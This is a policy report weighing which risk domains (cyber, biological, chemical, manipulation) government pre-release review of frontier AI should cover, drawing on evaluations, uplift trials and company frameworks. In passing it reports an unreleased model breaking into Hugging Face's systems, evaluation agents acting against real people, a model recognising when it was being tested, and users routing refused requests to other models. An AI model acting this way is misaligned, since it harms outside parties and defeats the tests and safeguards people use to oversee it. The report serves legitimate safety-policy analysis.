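In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers with long experience of disputes over environmental risk criticise a scenario from a 2025 RAND Corporation study. By their account, the study found it plausible that AI could cause human extinction by secretly producing huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases, but ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. The greenhouse scenario seems to fail as a reason to list a domain, because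 it assumes an enormous hidden takeover and it is hard to see which measurable skill of a present-day model would bring it closer.

For each path to harm, reviewers should ask who would take each step, which steps a model makes easier, and what stops people today, because a vivid story can make almost any path sound plausible. If the main obstacle to a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, a model that explains bomb design more clearly does not remove that obstacle.

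### Measurability before release

Evaluators need a test they can run before release and a score that tracks the harm, and cyber has both. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. No model successfully attacked a fully protected target, so the test can still measure improvement in stronger models.

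Manipulation fails this test for now. A researcher can measure whether a chatbot changes a volunteer's opinion, but the effect of a real campaign also depends on its fake accounts, its reach and what its opponents say. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Companies with access to similar research can disagree about a domain, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did over persuasion. Officials shouldn't assume that a danger is small because nobody can measure it. They could keep a research list like OpenAI's and pay for better tests. They also need a rule for inconclusive results. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. After more tests, it concluded by 1 September that the model had reached the critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.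 OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule that out. A government with a 30-day testing period would need a similar rule, or a developer could release a model because time ran out.

Some low scores are also less reliable than others. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. This is a particular problem for loss-of-control tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when nobody is checking.

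### Harm that nobody can repair

A contagious pathogen also passes this test, since nobody can recall it once it has spread. A model that wrongly rejects loan applicants mostly fails the test. It does real harm, but a regulator can find the pattern, stop the lender from using the model and order compensation.

OpenAI's criterion requires a harm to be either sudden or irremediable. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid for two days could therefore qualify, even though people can repair the damage. Influence operations are harder to include because their effects may build up over years, and a slow harm qualifies only if it is irremediable. However, a covert campaign that changed the result of an election would be very hard to undo.

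Reviewers should also ask whether the developer can reverse the release. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers at the first sign of trouble, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model. A domain where harm starts small and grows may therefore justify reviewing open-weight models, even if monitoring is enough for other models.

### Whether release is the right checkpoint

A pre-release review can prevent harm that begins when the public gets access. If a novice needs a public chatbot to make a weapon, stronger safeguards at launch could stop them.

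In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government review a month before launch would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers. A government that wants to prevent accidents during training would need access at those earlier stages.

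Self-improvement raises a similar problem, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company before any customer sees it. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at its "High" level for self-improvement. According to Infobae, before OpenAI expanded internal use of the model, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitor that can stop a model's tasks. A review of only the finished product would have come after the period when those precautions mattered most.

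### What government knows that the developer doesn't

Nuclear weapons pass this test, although they fail one of OpenAI's. OpenAI says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. A company therefore can't judge how much a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, but a government weapons laboratory may be able to. That is a reason for the government to evaluate models for this risk, if the domain also passes the tests for severity, uplift and path.

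AI self-improvement mostly fails this test. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in this domain if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. To judge that, officials would need access to the researchers, records of their work and their recollections of how they worked before, none of which officials have unless the company shares them.

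Government testers can still be useful without secret information, because a developer loses money if its own tests delay a product. Stelling and colleagues found that company policies largely lacked independent oversight of safety decisions, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. A private auditor could fill some of that gap, so the lack of independence supports outside testing in general more than government testing in particular.

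A domain can fail some of the seven tests and still need attention. If it fails on severity, uplift or path, it probably doesn't need special attention. If it passes those but fails on measurement, it needs research. If it fails only on the checkpoint, it needs review at another stage. When one kind of review doesn't suit a domain, the government should make sure someone is still responsible for it.

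### A formula for comparing domains

Passing the tests doesn't show that a domain is worth the money. A simple formula helps:

net value = added yearly probability of an incident × harm × chance that review prevents it − cost of testing and delay

"Added" probability is the increase that new models cause, so it excludes attacks that would have happened anyway. Severity is the test for harm. Uplift and path determine the added probability, while measurement, timing and government knowledge affect the chance of preventing the harm.

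All the figures in this example are invented.

| Domain | Added yearly probability | Harm | Chance that review prevents it | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 0.2 | $200 million | $10 million | $190 million |
| Cyberattacks | 5% | $10 billion | 0.3 | $150 million | $10 million | $140 million |
| Explosives | 5% | $50 million | 0.05 | $125,000 | $10 million | −$9.9 million |

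The biological attack is fifty times less likely than the cyberattack, but it ranks higher because it does a hundred times as much damage. Explosives rank far below both, and better evidence about probability wouldn't change that. Even if new models made one extra bombing certain every year, testing would prevent only $2.5 million of damage on average.

The biological case is more sensitive to the probability estimate. If the true probability is ten times lower, the expected benefit falls to $20 million, still twice the cost. If it is a hundred times lower, the benefit is $2 million, less than the cost. The break-even probability is 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000. Officials who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above that.

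The cost figure could also be wrong. If adding a domain delayed a valuable model by a month and cost the public $300 million, neither biological nor cyber testing would be worthwhile on these numbers. But teams can test several domains at once, so a new domain adds delay only if its tests take longer than any of the others.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula can make a guess look like a measurement. There is no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate a yearly rate from, and company policies don't supply the numbers either. When Stelling and colleagues looked for statements of the maximum risk a company would accept, expressed as probability and severity, all twelve companies scored below 25%.

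Averaging the guesses doesn't solve the problem. If officials think 0.1% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.05% and the expected benefit is about $101 million, almost all of it from the higher guess. The averaging is correct, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever offers the most alarming estimate, so officials should ask that person for the strongest evidence.

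Extreme losses can also sharply raise the average harm, even when they are rare. If one biological attack in a hundred did $100 trillion of damage, those attacks alone would add $1 trillion to the average. With a large enough loss, even a tiny probability can justify almost any expense. The path test should therefore come first, and a scenario that fails it shouldn't get an expected-loss estimate. If a scenario passes, a government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their homes against a ruinous fire.

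Officials can estimate the cost of rebuilding a hospital's computer system, but they will find it much harder to put a figure on an election that voters no longer trust, or on a government losing control of its own weapons. Leaving such harms out of the formula has the same effect as valuing them at zero. The analyst should describe them in words beside the result, so that whoever makes the decision has to weigh them openly.

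### Demonstrated and prospective risks

Some people would avoid most of these guesses by listing only demonstrated risks, meaning those that have already caused harm outside a test. The Commerce Department's instruction to CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks is close to this rule, but a risk can be demonstrable in a laboratory before it has hurt anyone.

The case for waiting is serious. People can imagine any number of dangers, and testing for an imaginary one takes experts away from a real one. Many kinds of misuse would also probably appear first on a small scale, where a company could notice them and respond. The essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that fear of misaligned AI has taken attention from more obvious misuse by people, though it doesn't go as far as demanding a past disaster. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable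 safeguards. It notes that the high-profile incidents happened during exercises meant to test the models' limits, and that OpenAI had deliberately turned off standard safeguards before the Hugging Face attack.

That attack still harmed a real company that had no part in the exercise. The paper also compares such exercises with test flights, which push a prototype aircraft to extremes to learn how it might fail before it carries passengers. This comparison is a good argument for testing before release.

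The main reply is that waiting for the first case is unsafe for some harms. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash. Stelling and colleagues argue that irreversible or global harms, such as those from AI-enabled biological weapons or loss of control over autonomous systems, remove this chance to learn. OpenAI accepted the point in the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which aimed to develop the science of evaluation "ahead of the first time it becomes necessary". The 2025 version adds that new risks may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

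This reply works better for some domains than for others. The first AI-written scam is a nuisance that officials can learn from before the next thousand, but the first successful release of an engineered pathogen could be a catastrophe. It is reasonable to wait for a real incident or a clear warning sign before listing a domain where harms start small. Where the first incident could do enormous harm, evidence that a model can help with a step that now stops attackers should be enough to list the domain.

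A government that adds a prospective domain should say in advance what evidence would lead it to remove that domain. It could, for example, commit to dropping the domain if two years of careful trials with the strongest models found no meaningful uplift. Supporters of including the domain would then have to say what would change their minds, and sceptics could hold them to it.

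## Cyber: why it came first and what review can achieve

Cyber risk was easier for officials to imagine than risk in any other domain, because criminals and foreign governments were breaking into the computers of hospitals and banks long before AI could help them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back because of its hacking skills, and American policy changed within two months.

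### From Mythos to the executive order

The Trump administration had until then tried to minimize AI regulation. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, Mythos helped alarm some federal officials enough for the White House to reverse course. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days to test a model. Trump dropped it because he feared losing ground to China, and the order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days.

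Much of the order concerns organisations that can't easily defend themselves. It directs agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reads this as a sign that the administration expects AI-assisted attacks to hit poorly defended infrastructure hardest.

Cyber also had tests ready. In a capture-the-flag exercise, evaluators hide a piece of text in a computer system and the model either retrieves it or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. UK AISI had run the same tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

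Some experts doubted that Mythos was a leap. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it scored 93% on a well-known software engineering test, only slightly above the top score of 87% that researchers had forecast for early 2026. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Mythos is no less dangerous for being close to the forecast, since a model can follow a predictable trend and still reach a level that defenders aren't ready for. Schneier's complaint is a good argument for having someone other than the developer run the tests.

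### UK AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April. Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, and Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete a year earlier. A real attack combines many skills, so the institute had also built a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the range, called The Last Ones, as a company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

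Mythos was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. This is independent evidence that Mythos was better at carrying out an attack, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Schneier, who was writing about flaws in real software.

The institute has since tested newer models and built harder ranges.

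| Model | Results published | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
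| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. But the newer version of Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems, which the earlier version had failed to complete. Both versions had the same name, and a review of the first would have been out of date within weeks.

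The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with flaws the testers had planted. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

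The December result has important limits. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error let the models start from a better position than intended. The network also had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

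### How fast the skill is growing

UK AISI measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

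UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The institute couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all of them every time, so the tests couldn't show how long a task would have to be before Mythos failed. Experts had timed themselves on little more than a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates.

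The institute also limited how much text a model could read and write during each task, to keep results comparable over time. This limit makes the newest models look weaker than they are. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but a review body should still expect a test that is hard this year to be too easy next year.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first time it had put any model at its highest danger level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. A model is Critical in cyber if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

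OpenAI based the decision partly on expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. Astra had also scored 100% on a public test of attack-building. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too.

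A company has commercial reasons both to exaggerate and to understate its model's power, so outside evidence is valuable. UK AISI's December result fits OpenAI's second condition fairly well, because the models had a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, and Help Net Security reports that they devised new techniques. The result is weaker evidence on the first condition, which concerns many real systems, because Zero Energy is one simulated network.

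OpenAI still put Astra on sale, though it delayed parts of the release to strengthen the safeguards and initially kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

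### The case for a head start

The main argument for reviewing cyber skills before release is that review can give defenders a head start. Suppose a bank gets access to a powerful model in June, finds a flaw in its payment software and fixes it in July. A criminal gang that gets an equally good model in December can no longer exploit that flaw.

Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees this as the purpose of Trump's order. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written with his colleague Vinh Nguyen, he calls the order an attempt to engineer "a cybersecurity window of opportunity" and doubts that defenders can make full use of it. The argument for such a window assumes that defenders can fix flaws quickly, that attackers would otherwise have used those flaws, and that attackers will have to wait for an equally good model.

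The bank's head start begins only after the order's 30-day review, when the bank gets the model as a "trusted partner". It lasts until the developer releases the model to everyone or a rival's model catches up.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Anthropic tried the idea on a large scale before the order existed. In Project Glasswing, which it began in April, about 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

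Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally have before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more patches soon.

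Progress was still slow in September, when Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger listed 202 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two numbers. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger.

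Comparing fixes with all 26,153 findings exaggerates the failure to patch, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone. A fairer comparison is with the 2,096 flaws that maintainers knew about and had not yet marked as fixed. At 202 fixes in five months, clearing that backlog would take more than four years. If the dashboard's figure of 421 fixes is right, it would take about two years. However, some of the flaws matter less than Anthropic first thought. Claude rated 91.5% of a sample as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly.

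After a patch is written, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. Ferren expects this to be hardest for school districts and water treatment plants, many of which haven't fixed far simpler security problems. He adds that the federal government has cut its cybersecurity workforce.

A head start can still help even if it doesn't clear the backlog. Mozilla's 271 fixes protect Firefox users no matter how slowly other projects patch their software. Early access probably helps most when one well-staffed company both writes the software and delivers the updates. Small utilities may benefit more from having someone install their updates than from access to a frontier model.

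### Attackers have cheaper methods

Ferren also objects that criminals may not need the flaws that defenders are fixing. A ransomware gang can buy stolen passwords more cheaply than it can develop a new attack with AI, and China's hackers already enter poorly defended infrastructure easily.

The British evidence supports him. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a noticeable rise since September in attacks that used autonomous AI tools. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were finding weak passwords and other results of years of neglect much faster than before. They weren't using new flaws, or even known flaws that organisations had failed to patch, so a perfect patching campaign would have stopped few of these attacks.

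But the same evidence is a reason for concern about AI's cyber skills. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), an article on the law and security site Lawfare, describes a hacker of questionable skill who used two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models supplied much of the expertise he seemed to lack. A review that tests only for brilliant new attacks could miss this kind of help, so evaluators should also measure how much a model speeds up ordinary attacks.

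New flaws may still matter more to patient, well-funded attackers whose targets have already fixed weak passwords. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC expects in its annual report that British infrastructure will face repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably from hostile states. A patching campaign could do more good against those attackers, although Ferren would answer that even states often get in by easier routes.

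### How soon other models catch up

A head start also ends when attackers get a model as good as the defenders'. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from tests of single skills, where GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind. The institute considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, but they are more relevant to concerns about complete attacks.

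Counting 4 to 7 months from April, an open-weight model would match the first Mythos between August and November 2026. UK AISI warned against using its estimate this way, because the models it tested had caught up with the frontier as it was before the large jump in April. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out in mid-July. According to Aspen Digital's summary, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest frontier models.

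Closed models from rival companies can catch up faster. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and solved The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. Its developer could at least monitor and ban users, which nobody can do for an open-weight model. American testing also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing an open-weight model.

If open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, a 30-day government test before any bank gets access takes up a quarter of the time defenders have. Agencies could avoid most of that delay by letting a few trusted defenders start work while the tests are running.

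Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. He is probably right about the long run, but four months was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws. The government also needs to know what the best closed models can do now so that it can warn people about the capabilities criminals may have next year.

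### Why the usual answer is staged access

A security engineer looks for the same flaws as an attacker, and often has to prove a flaw is real by showing that an attack on it works. They differ in who owns the system and what they intend to do next, and a model usually can't check either. In more than 1,000 sessions with the hacker in Uren's article, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, because his requests looked like legitimate security work.

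If a developer trained its model to refuse all such requests, the engineer would lose the model's help too, while the thief could turn to an open-weight model. Looser rules would help both. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that this makes cyber safeguards hard to design, and that to Anthropic's knowledge no developer had built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model with Mythos-level skills. Three months later, OpenAI decided that its own safeguards were strong enough, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

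Developers have therefore mostly responded to alarming cyber results by choosing who gets access first. Anthropic started with about 50 partners and in June added about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. OpenAI gave testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities before extending it to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The executive order similarly lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners. It is still unclear how officials will decide who qualifies. A rule that favours large, familiar companies would leave out the rural hospitals that the order is supposed to help.

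The government also tried refusal on 12 June, when it imposed export controls on the newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anyone using them for defence lost access at once, as did any attackers. Such an order may be justified as an emergency measure if someone has found a way past a model's safeguards, but it also ends the defenders' head start.

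### Cyber against the inclusion tests

Cyber easily passes the tests for measurability and a plausible path to harm. Government also knows more about what real attackers do than an AI developer could easily learn. The NCSC helped to review the security of the Zero Energy network, and it sees attacks that companies don't publicise. According to ITPro, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant.

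The evidence on uplift is weaker than the high scores suggest. UK AISI tested what the Astra models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. The hacker with 14 victims is a single case, and nobody knows how he would have done without AI. An uplift trial with people of different skill levels on the same simulated network could fill this gap.

Severity is also uncertain. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its new Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people, but "affect" could mean anything from a slow website to a hospital without power. An attack that shut down electricity across a region for weeks would meet almost any severity threshold. Most ransomware attacks would fall well short, and victims can usually restore their systems. The case for listing cyber therefore depends partly on rare large attacks and partly on how many smaller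 ones a single model might make possible.

Release is a sensible point to check for misuse risks, but it is too late to catch agents that break out during training or testing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October.

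Pre-deployment review should cover cyber, even if defenders never get all the time they need. A review can still check a developer's claims, find weaknesses in safeguards, help decide who gets access first and warn everyone else. But covering cyber commits the government to building harder tests for as long as models keep improving. The Zero Energy test took five months to prepare, and UK AISI is already working on its replacement.

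## Biological and chemical weapons: the case for adding them

The review under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber skills. The case for adding biological and chemical weapons rests on four claims:

1. The worst biological attacks would do more damage than the worst cyberattacks, and the damage would be harder to undo.
2. Frontier models now help with the expert work that such an attack requires.
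3. The government knows things about the threat that developers don't.
4. Developers can fix weak safeguards before release if someone finds the weaknesses in time.

The argument depends on all four. If models gave attackers no real help, for instance, the danger of an engineered pandemic would be a reason to fund vaccines but not to test models.

### The worst attacks and the usual ones

Covid-19 killed millions of people and reached nearly every country. A deliberately released pathogen that spread as easily could do the same, and the deaths could not be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

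Actual attacks have been much smaller. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried several times to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and killed nobody with them. Ransomware has cost far more money than the anthrax letters and the cult's biological attacks.

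The claim about severity is true mainly of agents that spread from person to person. With an agent that doesn't spread, the damage depends on how much the attacker makes and how many people it reaches, as it does with a bomb. Contagious agents also threaten the attacker's own side, which probably deters most governments and many terrorists. But a single group that doesn't care could start an outbreak, and the loss could be large enough to matter even if the probability is tiny.

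### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful public test of whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to complete a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet.

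Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The trial was too small to show that the models didn't help, or even to rule out that they doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. So few people succeeded in either group that they calculate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

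They then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though a benefit is more likely. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It would also be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for each task in a longer project, because the same statistical model gives an improvement of only about 1.3 times for the whole core sequence.

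People with models did tend to get further before they failed. More of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most untrained people into competent virologists. Of the 77 people with models, 73 failed to finish, even though the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. The trial is much weaker evidence about people with a biology degree, who may know which answers to distrust. It is also weak evidence about current models, because GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks of the trial and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

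Whether newer models would do better depends on why people failed. A more capable model can't do much about poor manual skill. But the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can reduce bad advice and have good commercial reasons to, because honest biologists want correct answers too.

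### Stronger results at a desk

Models helped novices far more when the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. The models were from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

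The comparison with experts probably overstates the novices' relative skill, because the novices had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The groups were also small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Still, these problems alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

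Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices were ignoring good advice or asking poor questions. The uplift from a model may therefore grow after its release as people learn to use it, even if the developer changes nothing.

UK AISI also found that non-experts who used frontier models to plan a laboratory experiment had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with a group using the internet alone. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that slightly more than half succeeded with a model.

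UK AISI reports that novices using a model have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in their randomised trial. UK AISI published no figures for its laboratory studies, and heavy users may have succeeded because they were more determined, so the trial is the better guide for now.

A trained scientist may gain more from a model's help than a novice would, because the scientist can carry out a good plan. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs a planning exercise. They earned about 64% of the available marks with a model's help and 37% with only the internet, although even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a trial of experts working in a laboratory. This gap is serious because experts would probably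 be the first people a model could help to do something catastrophic.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate their models

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High for biological and chemical risk since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. It uses this level for models that can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI applied the label to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help.

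Anthropic uses two thresholds. According to the online notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon.

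Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher one, CB-2. It gave Claude Opus 5 that rating in July, and in September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either. But it has become less confident in its judgements about CB-2. In June it called the judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make biological or chemical weapons, though it was uncertain.

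A developer can put a model in a dangerous category long before anyone has shown that it makes a novice succeed, so these ratings don't prove that a model would enable an attack. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards partly because the company's own trials had shown notable help with acquiring biological weapons. The model was later included in the laboratory trial, where the benefit to novices was small or absent.

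The ratings could also be too low. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations that people had to run, and that its newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. An outside reviewer limited to published evidence can't repeat those evaluations, but a government with access to the model could. The threshold has also moved. If *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the tracking site ConductAtlas, is right, CB-2 once concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a government that set its own threshold wouldn't have to judge whether it is one.

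### Scientists who hid who they were

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which customers, all working scientists, had used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no other company had published such evidence before. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

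In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. The platform's developers had set it up to send refused questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

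Another researcher spent weeks planning work on a virus that could cause a pandemic if it adapted to spread between people. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful.

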